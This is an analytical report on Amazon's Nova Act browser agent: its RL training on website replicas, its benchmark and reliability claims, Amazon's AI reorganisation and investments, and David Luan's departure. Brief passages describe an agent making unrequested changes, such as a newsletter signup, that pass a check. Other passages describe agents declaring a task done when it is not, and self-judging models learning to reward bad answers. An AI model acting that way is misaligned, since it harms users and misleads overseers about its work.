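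Checking only the result saves the lab from writing out a correct path for every task, and tasks often have more than one. But a long attempt produces only one piece of feedback, which doesn't show which click caused a failure, so the model needs a great many attempts. A check also covers only what its designer thought of. An agent that books the right flight and also signs the customer up for a newsletter would pass unless the designer had also tested for unwanted changes. Amazon's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* lists designing tasks and verifying success at scale among the core problems of building such agents.

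It would be much harder to train this way on real websites. An agent practising on an airline's site could buy thousands of real tickets, and prices would keep changing, so the same actions could succeed one day and fail the next. A trainer also can't make a real shop run out of stock so that the agent can practise dealing with it. *REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) gives much the same reasons for using replicas in a benchmark that later included Nova Act. The risk with replicas is that the agent learns them too well and does worse on sites that behave differently.

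Amazon also trained the model together with the software that controls the browser. AWS's *Build reliable AI agents for UI workflow automation with Amazon Nova Act* presents this as a major reason for Nova Act's reliability. This is plausible, because many failures arise in the interaction between the model and the page. For instance, a site may need a moment to load after the agent types a postcode, and an agent that acts too soon will try to click something that isn't there yet. A model trained with the real controller can learn to wait for the page to load.

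It is less clear how much RL went into the first release. Amazon called the March 2025 model an early checkpoint from a much larger training programme and wrote about large-scale RL mostly as something agents would need. Its later posts describe RL as central to how Nova Act works, so much of the benefit probably came after the launch.

### The tests Amazon published in March 2025

Amazon released Nova Act with results from three tests of whether a model could find and use the right element on a screen. The company ran its own comparisons of Nova Act against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent (CUA).

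| Test | What the model had to use | Nova Act | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenAI CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot Web Text | Text on the page, such as a font-size setting | 93.9% | 90.0% | 88.3% |
| ScreenSpot Web Icon | Icons and other visual elements | 87.9% | 85.4% | 80.6% |
| GroundUI Web | A range of web page elements | 80.5% | 82.5% | 82.3% |

Amazon called this best-in-class performance, although Nova Act came last of the three models on GroundUI Web. Amazon gave the other models simple prompts, such as instructions to click on a named element. It tried alternatives and found they didn't help, but acknowledged that others might find better prompts.

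The lead on the first test matters more when a task takes many clicks. If an agent had to make ten such clicks in a row without recovering from mistakes, 93.9% accuracy per click would give it a 53% chance of success, against 35% at 90.0%. This explains why the lab cared about a few percentage points, although real clicks vary in difficulty, so these figures aren't forecasts for real tasks.

These tests didn't measure most of what makes an agent useful, such as whether it can plan a sequence of actions, notice an error or stop at the right time. Amazon knew this, and wrote that the best models at the time completed only 30% to 60% of full web tasks. It had chosen to work on individual steps first, and said Nova Act scored above 90% in internal tests of interface elements that other models often failed to handle, such as date pickers, drop-down menus and pop-ups.

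### From free preview to paid service

Amazon released Nova Act, a tool for filling in forms, in March as a research preview for developers. In VentureBeat's *What you need to know about Amazon Nova Act*, Luan called it a "new experimental AI model". He made a larger claim in GeekWire's *Amazon unveils Nova Act, moving further into the AI agent race*, calling agents "the last missing piece on the path to general intelligence".

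On 16 July 2025, AWS (2025) announced a second preview, which added AWS's security, storage and cloud browser services, for selected customers who wanted to use their agents for real work. AWS made Nova Act generally available on 2 December 2025, according to its *Build agents to automate production UI workflows with Amazon Nova Act (GA)* (2025). The paid service added a website for trying out agents without writing code, a console for reviewing each run, and tools for bringing in a human. At first AWS offered it only from its Northern Virginia data centres. AWS was still selling it after Amazon closed the San Francisco site in July 2026, as AI Engineer's *Agents, codebases, and teams* notes.

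AWS charges $4.75 for each hour that an agent works, so a ten-minute job costs about 79 cents. It charges for each agent running in parallel, but not for time spent waiting for a person. If one attempt in ten fails and AWS charges for that too, each completed job costs about 88 cents, plus the cost of fixing the failures. Charging by time makes costs easy to predict, but customers pay more when a website is slow.

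Most of the details about customers come from *Building AI agents that actually work*, the Amazon lab's post on the December release. The car rental company Hertz used Nova Act to test whether customers could make, change and cancel reservations on its website, which staff had previously checked by hand. Mu Qiao, a senior director at Hertz, said work that used to take weeks now took hours and the company was releasing software five times faster.

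1Password, which makes a password manager, had a harder problem because every website handles logins a little differently, but it got a single prompt to work across hundreds of sites. In Kazuya's transcript, 1Password engineer Floris van der Grinten explained that the company's existing software recognises login forms using general rules and fills them in. Its planned replacement, Universal Sign-On, would log the user in by whatever method a site used, including a password, a one-time code or a Google account.

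Amazon also used Nova Act itself. Alexa+, the newer version of its voice assistant, used it from the start to do things on websites that lacked a direct software connection. Amazon Leo, the company's satellite internet business, used it for testing. To reduce cost and uncertainty, the agent works out how to complete a test the first time, and the system records what it did. Later tests replay the recording without the model, three times faster and with no AI cost, until a change to the site requires an update. According to the transcript's summary, Leo automated 200 test scenarios and saved 60 days of developers' time.

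Testing was also the main use at Tyler Technologies, which supplies software to the public sector, and at Katalon, which makes testing tools. It is a sensible place to start because if the agent gets stuck, a person loses some time looking into a false alarm, whereas a mistake in a payment could cost a customer money. However, an agent that is good at working around a broken button may complete a booking and pass a website that should have failed.

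### What Amazon meant by 90% reliability

Amazon's main claim about Nova Act was that it worked about 90% of the time, but the wording varied. In July 2025, Amazon said the agent was achieving "90%+ end-to-end reliability" on early business customers' tasks. In its December press release, Amazon (2025) put reliability at 90% for workflows that early customers had built. In a post about the same release, AWS promised "over 90% task reliability at scale" without mentioning early customers.

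The earlier wording is easier to defend. The speaker at the AWS conference was talking about workflows that customers were deploying in production, so somebody had already chosen a suitable task, rewritten the instructions and tested the result. The figure probably excludes jobs that never worked well enough to deploy. So 90% is useful to a company willing to do this work, but it isn't the chance that Nova Act will succeed at a new task on the first try.

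Amazon's posts also don't say how many customers or runs the figure covers, how long the tasks were or how often a person stepped in. Human intervention matters a great deal because AWS counts a workflow as successful only if it finishes as instructed, without errors that need manual intervention, and meets safety and fairness standards. The posts don't say whether customers used this strict definition.

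An average can also hide large differences in how predictable an agent is. AWS reports its own test scores as averages, typically over five runs. An agent could score 90% by completing nine tasks every time and always failing the tenth, which a customer could avoid. It could also score 90% by failing a random 10% of its attempts at each task. It would then complete any given task five times in a row only 59% of the time, and the customer would have to check everything.

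A 90% success rate would be far too low for some customers. Sola Systems, a startup that automates office work, told Amazon that it ran important processes hundreds of thousands of times a month "where errors aren't acceptable". At 90%, even 100,000 runs would produce 10,000 failures. Either Sola was doing much better than 90% or it had a good way of catching failures before they caused harm. A company with a few hundred forms to fill in could accept 90% more easily, as long as it knew which ones had failed.

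### The REAL benchmark

REAL is a better test of whether an agent can complete whole tasks. Garg and colleagues built working replicas of 11 websites, including Amazon, Airbnb, Gmail, LinkedIn and Uber, and wrote 112 tasks for them. In one, the agent must find the last place the user stayed in London, book it again for two nights in December if its rating is high enough, and message the landlord, mentioning the earlier stay. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, to test whether the agent reports that it can't complete them.

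Each task earns one point or none. When the agent has to make a change, such as a booking, a program compares the data that the site stores in the browser before and after, and every required change has to match exactly. When the agent has to find information, a language model marks its answer against a list of criteria. Some tasks require the agent to pass both checks.

The first results, in April 2025, were poor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, completing 41% of tasks when it had time to reason, and OpenAI's CUA completed only 7%. In Amazon's tests a month earlier, the same two products had found the right text on a page about 90% and 88% of the time. The difference in their clicking accuracy is far too small to explain this drop. Garg and colleagues looked at CUA's attempts and found that irrelevant details often distracted it and that it left the last steps of several tasks undone.

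They also found that agents relied more on their memory of what they had done than on the current page. In the Amazon replica, an agent trying to buy two items might fail to add the second, check out with only one in the cart, and treat the task as finished. Nova Act's loop has to avoid this kind of mistake because the model itself decides when the task is done.

Nova Act did fairly well on the REAL benchmark, but it isn't first in the public results. Stanford AIMS Lab's online results list, *REAL*, shows Nova Act version 1.0 in eighth place at 63.5%, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 61.8% and behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 74.7%. The page doesn't date the Nova Act run, but Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September 2025, so the list as a whole is from that autumn or later.

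Amazon gave a more favorable account in December 2025, saying Nova Act performed better than other models on both versions of REAL and on WorkArena, a test that uses business software. At the conference, the lab's speaker said Nova Act had beaten models of similar size, such as Anthropic's Haiku, and the much larger Sonnet. Two newer Sonnet models rank above Nova Act on the Stanford list.

Both accounts could be honest, because REAL scores depend heavily on how someone runs the test. The Stanford list includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning twice, at 41.1% and 71.8%. It also covers 233 test items, more than twice the original 112, and some systems have no result for some items, so two systems may have attempted different tasks. The 63.5% score is good evidence that Nova Act was competitive at the time, but its eighth-place rank means little.

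The scoring may also be too harsh. *WAREX* (2025) reran REAL's tasks to study how reliable agents are. It used a language model to judge success because it found this more accurate than checking the stored data. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) found more generally that fixed rules tend to undercount web agents' successes. An agent can do what the user wanted in a way that the rule's author didn't expect.

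REAL is also easier than real websites in some ways, because the agent starts out logged in and the replicas have no CAPTCHAs or other defences against automated visitors. The benchmark's maker, AGI, Inc. (no relation to Amazon's AGI organisation), has an interest in the results, since its *What is REAL Bench?* reports scores for its own agents. One of them reached 99.8% on 1,000 shopping tasks on a REAL replica, while an earlier agent scored about 45% on the benchmark itself. Although the agents differed, the gap fits Amazon's experience that narrow, well-practised jobs are much easier to make reliable.

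### How far agents had come by late 2026

When Nova Act launched, Amazon could say that the best models failed at least 40% of full web tasks. By 2026 this was out of date. Steel's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 99.19% on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 popular live websites, including searching, shopping and filling in forms. The top score it lists on Online-Mind2Web, another test on live websites, is 97.0%, from a service called Browser Use Cloud.

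These scores suggest that the advantage Amazon had hoped for in 2025 was getting harder to keep. The WebVoyager leader used a general-purpose model, so a company no longer needed a model specially trained for browsers to get very good results on ordinary websites. The scores aren't directly comparable with Nova Act's 63.5% on REAL, because the tasks and scoring are different. Nor are they directly comparable with Amazon's 90%, which came from customers' own work, and business software is often more unusual than a popular shopping site.

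Agents were also starting to work outside the browser, which Nova Act had only begun to do. OSWorld-Verified tests them on a whole computer, including desktop programs. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.9% in October 2025, about a month before Nova Act became a paid service. Its score fell to 58.1% when it was allowed 50 steps instead of 100, so some of its successes needed a lot of steps.

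Researchers have since written much longer tests. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes 108 computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each. Agents can earn partial credit for the checkpoints they pass, but Epoch AI's main chart counts a task only when the agent passes every one. Princeton HAL's *Online Mind2Web* says the group, which runs an independent leaderboard for web agents, has paused adding new models to work on measuring reliability.

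## Amazon's AI organisation and strategy before he left

Amazon set up its AGI organisation in 2023, more than a year before Luan's lab opened. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Amazon was rushing to build a competitive language model. In mid-2023 it made Rohit Prasad senior vice president and head scientist for AGI, according to GeekWire. Prasad had worked on Alexa since 2013. Goldman reported that almost all the leaders of his new team also came from Alexa, and that Amazon hoped a better model would revive the assistant.

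In June 2024, the month Amazon hired Luan, Fortune reported that more than a dozen people who had worked on Alexa thought Amazon had wasted its chance to lead in AI, partly because it lacked suitable data. Prasad had urged the team to "get some magic" out of the language model.

Amazon released the first Nova models that December, which gave Prasad's organisation a product to sell. When Fortune (2024) asked Prasad why Amazon hadn't turned to Anthropic for new models, he pointed to "urgent" needs inside the company, such as making video recaps for Prime Video, and said that as far as he knew Anthropic didn't offer video generation. That is a good reason to build a video model, but it doesn't explain why Amazon also built language models, which Anthropic was already selling through AWS.

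Prasad's organisation went on to build models for text, images, video and speech. It also ran the models behind Alexa, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025). Luan's lab worked alongside these teams, but its job was long-term research, according to *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型*, 李's later summary of Business Insider's reporting. The lab also shipped a product within four months of opening. By December 2025 it was building Nova Act on a customised Nova 2 Lite, so it depended on the main Nova teams for its underlying model.

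Prasad and Luan also expected different things from AGI. Luan wanted a single agent that could learn any useful job on a computer. Prasad told GeekWire that Silicon Valley tended to portray AGI as "some kind of a god power", and that he was working on "generally intelligent systems that you can specialize for your purpose".

### The reorganisation of December 2025

On 17 December 2025, Andy Jassy told employees that Prasad would leave at the end of the year and that Peter DeSantis would run a new organisation combining the AGI division, Amazon's custom chip business and its quantum computing research. DeSantis would report directly to Jassy, as Prasad had.

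DeSantis had made his career in computing infrastructure rather than AI research. In the memo, which Amazon published, Jassy credited him with leading the 2006 launch of EC2, the AWS service that rents out computers, and Amazon's 2015 purchase of the chip designer Annapurna Labs. He later ran the company's data centres. Jassy chose Pieter Abbeel to lead the AGI organisation's frontier model research team, which builds the base model, a general model that other teams adapt for particular uses. Abbeel also continued to work with Amazon's robotics team.

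Abbeel had signed the AGI Lab's founding announcement with Luan a year earlier. He now led the company's most important model project, while Luan still ran the lab. Jassy did not mention Luan or the lab in his memo, and left DeSantis to announce "the rest of the organizational design".

Jassy argued for the change by saying that Amazon could gain from improving its models, chips and cloud software together. This makes sense, since people who know a chip well can design a model to run cheaply on it, and chip designers can learn from how models train. But Amazon was already getting some of this benefit from Anthropic. When Amazon announced a new investment in Anthropic in April 2026, it said that engineers from the two companies talked almost every day and that Anthropic's training work was shaping the next generation of Amazon's chips. DeSantis was therefore responsible for both Nova and the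 chips that one of Nova's main competitors used.

Jassy wrote that Prasad had "decided to leave" but gave no reason. The news surprised people because two weeks earlier Prasad had been promoting the new Nova 2 models at AWS's annual conference. He had told GeekWire that Nova Forge, a service for customising the models, was "a game changer".

According to 李, Prasad had pursued many kinds of model at once, while DeSantis wanted to concentrate Amazon's engineers and computing power on a few. This fits what Amazon did later, but the account comes from unnamed people in July 2026, after Amazon had cut back most of the Nova line, so it is weaker evidence of what Jassy was thinking in December.

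The reorganisation also left Amazon's work on agents divided. In a separate memo, AWS chief executive Matt Garman listed seven AWS groups, including one for agentic AI under Swami Sivasubramanian. Luan described himself as leading Amazon's research and development on agents, as CRN reported, but AWS had its own executive for selling them.

### Why Amazon backs its competitors

AWS sells access to AI models through a service called Bedrock. A business can use it to run Nova, Anthropic's Claude or models from several other companies without buying its own chips. According to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, Jassy predicted on a call with investors in October 2026 that six to eight comparable frontier models would exist within two or three years and that most businesses would use several, sometimes in one application. If he is right, AWS is better off selling many models than depending on one.

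Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Herrera (2026) for *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet* that Amazon often makes its own versions of services it offers customers. Herrera compared Amazon's apparent bet on efficiency and low prices in AI to how it had succeeded in retail. He wrote that for most of the period since ChatGPT's release, Amazon had been valuable to the AI industry mainly as a host for companies such as Anthropic, and that its strategy had "lacked some focus".

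Amazon earns money whichever model a customer picks. When a business buys Claude through its AWS account, AWS keeps a fee, and Anthropic pays AWS for much of the computing power behind it. Amazon doesn't have to share revenue from Nova with an outside lab. An in-house model probably also helps Amazon bargain with its suppliers and gives it a fallback if one of them raises prices or moves to another cloud.

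Amazon also owns part of Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows its investments on the day Luan announced his departure, what it announced three days later, and the latest totals.

| Company | Invested by 24 February 2026 | Announced on 27 February | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $8 billion | Nothing new | About $18 billion (November 2026) |
| OpenAI | Nothing announced | $15 billion, then $35 billion if certain conditions were met | $50 billion (July 2026) |

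Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023. In April 2026 it put in another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, tied to commercial milestones. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon had invested about $18 billion by the time Anthropic went public in November. Amazon's 14.6% stake was worth about $161 billion at the offer price, and it also holds notes that could convert into enough shares to raise its stake to 23.6%. None of the shares carry votes, so Amazon can't outvote Anthropic's founders.

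By December 2025, OpenAI had agreed to spend $38 billion on AWS, and Goldman had noted reports that Amazon was discussing a $10 billion investment in the company. On Friday 27 February, Amazon announced a $50 billion investment, and OpenAI raised its cloud commitment by $100 billion over eight years. That was probably Luan's last day, but the investment talks had been going on since at least December, so the timing doesn't show that the investment and his departure were connected.

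Tom's Hardware relayed a report that the conditions on the remaining $35 billion might include an initial public offering by OpenAI. But Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by the end of July, in instalments of $15 billion, $13.7 billion and $21.3 billion, according to TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, which cites Amazon's quarterly filing. OpenAI was still private at that point. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* puts the resulting stake at roughly 5%.

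Even on the highest estimate of what Amazon paid in the Adept deal, its OpenAI investment was more than a hundred times larger.

### Competing for chips and customers

Training and running Nova takes chips, electricity and data-centre space that AWS could otherwise rent out. OpenAI's two agreements with AWS come to $138 billion, and Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Some of this is Amazon's own investment coming back as cloud revenue. An in-house team that asks for more chips has to offer Amazon something worth more than the income from renting them out.

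The outside labs also use a lot of Amazon's computing capacity. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Project Rainier, a cluster Amazon built with nearly half a million of its Trainium2 AI chips. OpenAI agreed in February to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, and in April Anthropic secured up to 5 gigawatts. AI companies measure data centres in gigawatts because electricity limits how many chips they can run.

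Amazon hasn't made public how it divides its chips between Nova and its cloud customers. DeSantis controlled chip design, but Garman's list put infrastructure in AWS, so DeSantis may not have had the final say over who used the chips. At Google, Luan had seen the danger of spreading computing power too thinly, and he had set up his own lab to avoid it. But Amazon had stronger reasons than Google to spread its chips around, because many of those asking for them were paying customers.

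In the prospectus it published before going public, Anthropic warned investors that cloud providers might put their own computing needs, or those of "competitors in which they have invested", ahead of Anthropic's. It said they could also learn things about its business that would help them compete. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said the ownership stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had concerned regulators.

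Nova also had to compete with other companies' models inside Amazon. The newer Alexa used Claude to answer some questions. The shopping assistant, Rufus, combined Nova with Anthropic's models, and the coding tool Kiro used Anthropic's models but not Nova, as The Information reported. Under the February agreement, OpenAI would also develop customised models for Amazon's consumer products. Amazon said these would "complement" Nova, but they would compete with it whenever a product team had to choose between them.

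### How good Nova was

Nova was improving fast in early 2026 but still trailed the best models. Nova 2 Pro, the most capable new Nova model, scored 62 on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from ten benchmarks. Its predecessor, Nova Premier, scored 32, and the leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 73. These figures come from *Amazon Steps Forward*, an article in the DeepLearning.AI newsletter. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, sits on Amazon's board.

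Artificial Analysis then replaced some of the easier tests with harder ones based on business work. On the new version, Nova 2 Pro scored 36 and Nova Premier 19, according to LabIndex's *Amazon Nova 2*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 51, as *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports. Nova 2 Pro's gap to the leader grew from 11 points to 15, which suggests that it did relatively worse on harder work. The comparison is a little unfair because both Nova 2 Pro scores come from its medium reasoning setting. A higher setting lets a model reason for longer and often improves its results.

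Amazon's own comparisons were closer. Amazon found Nova 2 Pro equal to or better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro on 8 of 16 and GPT-5.1 on 8 of 18. Nova was especially good at some of the skills agents need. It tied for first place, with 93%, on a test of customer service tasks for a telecoms company, and it beat GPT-5.1 at following instructions. So Luan's lab was working in one of the areas where Amazon's models were strongest.

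Few customers could use Nova 2 Pro, however. Amazon offered it as a preview through Nova Forge, which cost $100,000 a year. Ordinary AWS customers could instead use Nova 2 Lite, which Amazon compared with its competitors' smaller, cheaper models.

Amazon emphasised price from the beginning. When Jassy introduced Nova in 2024, the first feature on his slide was "75% more cost effective" (Fortune, 2024). A year later, Amazon (2025) described Nova 2's combination of price and performance as "industry-leading". AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Nova 2 Lite cost $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written, while Nova 2 Pro cost $1.25 and $10. Reading a million tokens of documents and writing 100,000 tokens of summaries would cost 55 cents with Lite and $2.25 with Pro.

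Those are low prices for that much work, but they don't prove that Nova was the best value. Customers pay for the tokens a reasoning model writes while thinking, so a model with a low price per token can cost more per job if it thinks for longer. Fixing a model's mistakes also costs a business money, and can easily cost more than the tokens.

Jassy wrote in his December memo that "tens of thousands of companies" were using Nova's twelve models. He didn't say how much they used them, so the count may include companies running only one small experiment. Four months later, Amazon said more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on AWS. The two statements differ in date and wording, but Claude was probably well ahead of Nova on Amazon's own cloud.

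Some employees called the in-house AI tools "Amazon Basics", after the company's brand of cheap household goods, according to a Shopifreaks newsletter item, *Amazon struggles to replace rival AI with in-house Nova models* (7 January 2026). The original report is almost certainly Catherine Perloff's article in The Information, *Amazon Tries to Move Beyond AI Basics*. Perloff described Nova as a reliable, cheap alternative to the most advanced models but not a full replacement for them, and wrote that Amazon's reliance on other companies' models worried some people inside the company.

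It is hard to know how many employees used the nickname, but Perloff's examples are more concrete, and Amazon later listed Kiro among the products that Claude powered. Her description also fits the test scores and Amazon's marketing, which put price first. Many businesses can use a cheap model that does ordinary work well, but it was a modest result for an organisation named after AGI.

Shopifreaks also reported that executives had told Amazon's teams to focus on post-training, the later stage of training in which developers use methods such as reinforcement learning to improve a base model at particular tasks. If the report is right, shortly before Luan left, Amazon was putting more effort into the kind of work his lab specialised in.

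### The $200 billion spending plan

On 5 February 2026, less than three weeks before Luan's announcement, Amazon said it expected to spend about $200 billion that year on capital projects in AI, chips, robots and satellites. Jassy said the money would go "predominantly" to AWS, and that most of AWS's share would be for AI, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Falls Most Since August on $200 Billion Spending Vow* (2026).

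Amazon spent about $130 billion in 2025, and analysts had expected it to spend about $150 billion in 2026. Its shares had their biggest fall in six months because investors worried that the spending might not pay off.

Most of the planned $200 billion was for data centres and equipment that AWS uses to serve its customers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, rather than for Nova. Amazon's own model teams therefore still had to compete for chips, even though the company could spend more on AI than almost any other.

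Amazon raised the plan to $220 billion in July, D'Innocenzio (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. In October, Jassy said the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast.

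## Why he left and what he did next

In the parts of his post that GeekWire quoted, Luan gave only one reason for leaving. He thought AGI was "so close" that he wanted to spend "100% of my time on teaching AI systems brand new capabilities". He wrote that Amazon still had plenty of exciting work and that he had chances to run more areas there. He also wrote, "I have a bet for what's next", but did not say what the bet was.

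Luan's remark about more areas could mean that Amazon had offered him a bigger job, or only that he thought he could get one. Either way, he described a choice between managing more and doing research full time. At OpenAI he had given up most of his own research to build an organisation. He had also launched a paid AWS service in his last year at Amazon, so "100%" probably means that other work had been taking up a lot of his time.

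His new plan sounds much like his old job, since Amazon had set up the lab to develop "new foundational capabilities" for agents. This suggests he thought he could do the work better elsewhere.

### What he meant by new capabilities

Luan explained his thinking most fully in an August 2025 interview for The Verge's podcast Decoder, published in edited form as *Amazon is betting on agents to win the AI race* (Heath, 2025). He complained that AI companies were putting too much effort into things their models could already do. He compared their competition over benchmark scores to the early days of digital cameras, when makers advertised ever more megapixels but the photos didn't get much better. He thought chat and coding were just the first two uses that people knew worked well, and that there were many other abilities nobody had worked out how to measure.

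Luan gave drug discovery as an example. A chatbot asked to find a molecule that binds to a particular receptor will summarise the research and suggest things to try. He wanted an agent that a scientist could connect to laboratory equipment. The agent would read the literature, choose the best next experiment, run it, react to the result and keep going until it found the molecule.

He also thought ordinary language models were becoming more alike. He cited an idea from Phillip Isola, an MIT professor and former OpenAI colleague, that models trained on more and more data end up with the same picture of the world, because all the data comes from one reality. Luan told Heath that this hadn't happened with agents, because they need a different kind of training. A model that copies text learns which word tends to come next, but an agent has to learn the effects of its actions, such as clicking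 "delete".

His method for teaching this was self-play on a very large scale. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had used self-play to beat the best human players at Go. Its program played games against itself, and training rewarded whatever beat its earlier versions, until it made moves no person had seen before. Luan's lab wanted to do the same for office work. Its gyms would include imitations of accounting software, medical record systems and engineering design programs. In each one, the model would propose its own goal, attempt it and work out whether it had succeeded.

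Go is an easier case because the rules determine who won. Checking whether a model has given good legal advice is much harder. On Unsupervised Learning, Luan suggested using the model as the judge. He said models had always been better at judging their work than at doing it, so training could make a model keep trying until it met its own standard. This works only if the model judges well, because one that mistakes bad answers for good ones will learn to give more bad answers.

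Luan's best-known line, that agents were "the last missing piece on the path to general intelligence", comes from an interview he gave GeekWire to promote Nova Act. Five months later he was more careful, telling Heath that learning from consequences was "one of the big missing pieces" and that four crucial research problems remained, which he didn't list. From this wording one can only guess at his 2026 bet, which could be on one of the other problems or just as easily on a new way of building agents.

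He was also vague about what "close" meant. In August 2025 he talked about AGI being two to five years away and said the exact number didn't matter, because even five years wasn't long. That range was for the technology itself. On Unsupervised Learning he predicted that society would take quite a while to make good use of such systems, because speeding up one part of a job only moves the bottleneck elsewhere.

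Luan told Heath that his own lab was less than a year from a "GPT for RL agents" moment, when training on a huge number of gyms would improve agents as dramatically as the GPT models had improved text. He left about halfway through that period. The version of Nova Act that AWS began selling in December 2025 still couldn't operate desktop programs, so it was well short of the agent he had described. He may have thought the lab could finish building that agent without him, or he may have stopped believing that Amazon would build it first, and the public evidence fits both explanations.

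### Why he had joined Amazon

Luan told Heath that he went to Amazon mainly for computing power. He believed a lab had to be at the frontier of computing to be at the frontier of AI, and that Adept couldn't afford it. Adept could have sold small models to businesses, or helped them install agents built on somebody else's model, but neither appealed to him. He thought each of the four remaining research problems would take a cluster of chips costing at least $10 billion, and Adept had raised about 4% of that in total.

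Luan said text from the web was running out and wasn't much use for training agents anyway. Agents needed realistic places to practise and examples of people doing long, multi-step jobs, and money alone couldn't easily buy these. Amazon had teams doing almost every kind of office work, from procurement for its shops to running One Medical, its chain of clinics, and many wanted to try his lab's agents.

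All this makes his departure harder to explain, since a new company would have neither Amazon's chips nor its internal workflows. But he also told Heath that newcomers can catch up whenever the best way of training models changes, because the leading labs have to throw away a lot of what they built. He thought this had helped Google when models began to handle images as well as text, and DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, when models began to reason at length. On Unsupervised Learning he said he used to expect each lead to build on the last, but had seen very little of that.

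Luan had used this argument to explain how Amazon could reach the frontier despite starting late. It applies at least as well to a startup that can get enough chips. In 2024 he seems to have decided that the chips mattered more. If he now plans to run a startup, he has either found an idea that needs fewer chips or expects someone else to pay for them.

### Did Amazon sideline him or starve his lab?

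Luan may have lost standing in the reorganisation two months before he left, when Abbeel, a co-founder, got the bigger job of running the frontier model team and Prasad, the boss who had hired Luan, was leaving. Many executives would start looking for another job after changes like these.

Luan's own account is evidence against this explanation. In the extracts that CRN published, he wrote that he was "grateful for the trust our execs placed in me". People say such things in farewell posts whether or not they mean them, but he also mentioned the chance to run more areas. He didn't need to mention it, and an executive whom Amazon was pushing aside would be less likely to have that chance. He may not have wanted Abbeel's job either, since he had said publicly that general models were converging and that a late starter should bet on something new. It is unknown whether Jassy considered him for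 the post or whether the reorganisation reduced his budget or authority. The timing makes this explanation plausible, but nothing more direct supports it.

Another possible reason is a shortage of computing power. Amazon had large customers competing for its chips, and it was about to announce its investment in OpenAI. A lab of fewer than a hundred people was probably never going to get the enormous clusters Luan thought he needed. Bonifield described his exit in the context of Amazon's struggle to keep up in AI, and a company that is behind has good reason to use its chips for its main model.

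But Luan told Heath that Amazon let his team "run pretty independently". He also said that "tiny teams with lots of compute" were the right way to build a frontier lab, and that he was doing this at Amazon. He was unlikely to complain to a journalist while still an Amazon executive, and he was speaking four months before DeSantis took over. Still, he volunteered the point about computing power while giving career advice.

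A lack of chips would also be an odd reason to start a company, since a new company would usually have far fewer than Amazon. That reason would make more sense if he planned to join another large lab, or if his group actually got only a small share of Amazon's chips, but that share isn't public.

### Was he free to go?

Companies that hire a startup's leaders often pay them partly in shares or bonuses spread over several years, to encourage them to stay. Luan might have waited for a large payment and then left. Two of his co-founders, Augustus Odena and Maxwell Nye, each stayed at Amazon about a year, which could fit a payment on the first anniversary.

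The dates give little support to this theory in Luan's case. He left after about twenty months, around four months before a two-year agreement would normally have ended. Erich Elsen left after only four months, so whatever Amazon had promised him wasn't enough to keep him. The contracts are private and may have differed from person to person. An eighteen-month agreement, for example, would have ended in December 2025 and would fit Luan's timing well. But nearly any departure date fits some possible contract, so the theory can't be tested without the terms.

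### Money for new labs

The evidence that Luan could have raised money is much better. On 20 January 2026, five weeks before his post, the three-month-old startup Humans& raised $480 million at a $4.48 billion valuation, according to *Humans&, a ‘human-centric’ AI startup* (Bellan, 2026). The startup's founders, who had worked at Anthropic, xAI and Google, raised more in their first round than Adept did in its whole existence.

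Ten days later, Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver, one of DeepMind's best-known researchers, had left to found his own lab, Ineffable Intelligence. Silver had helped build the Go program that Luan liked to cite. So in the month before Luan announced his exit, other prominent researchers were making the same move, and investors were funding at least some of these moves.

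Funding rounds got bigger after Luan left. On 10 March, Yann LeCun's new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, announced it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). TechBriefly (2026) reported that LeCun had left Meta at the end of 2025 and that his company had about a dozen employees. The company had therefore raised more than $80 million per employee. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, invested in both Humans& and LeCun's company.

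Discovery Loop raised even more. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, started the company with three colleagues in August to build AI for machine learning, science and engineering. On 2 December, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that it had raised $1.2 billion and had a founding team of 43. He wrote that it was already running experiments "at a scale on par with much larger organizations". He has an interest in saying so, but if he is right, a small lab no longer needs to join a company like Amazon to begin serious research.

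Luan decided in February, so the later rounds can't have influenced him, but they show that investors stayed keen. He probably knew how much his experience was worth. He told Heath that there were fewer than 150 people in the world he would trust with a giant computing budget, and that the high price of hiring them was "totally rational". He had also founded two companies before, and the phrase "swing at the next idea" in his post sounds like something a founder would say.

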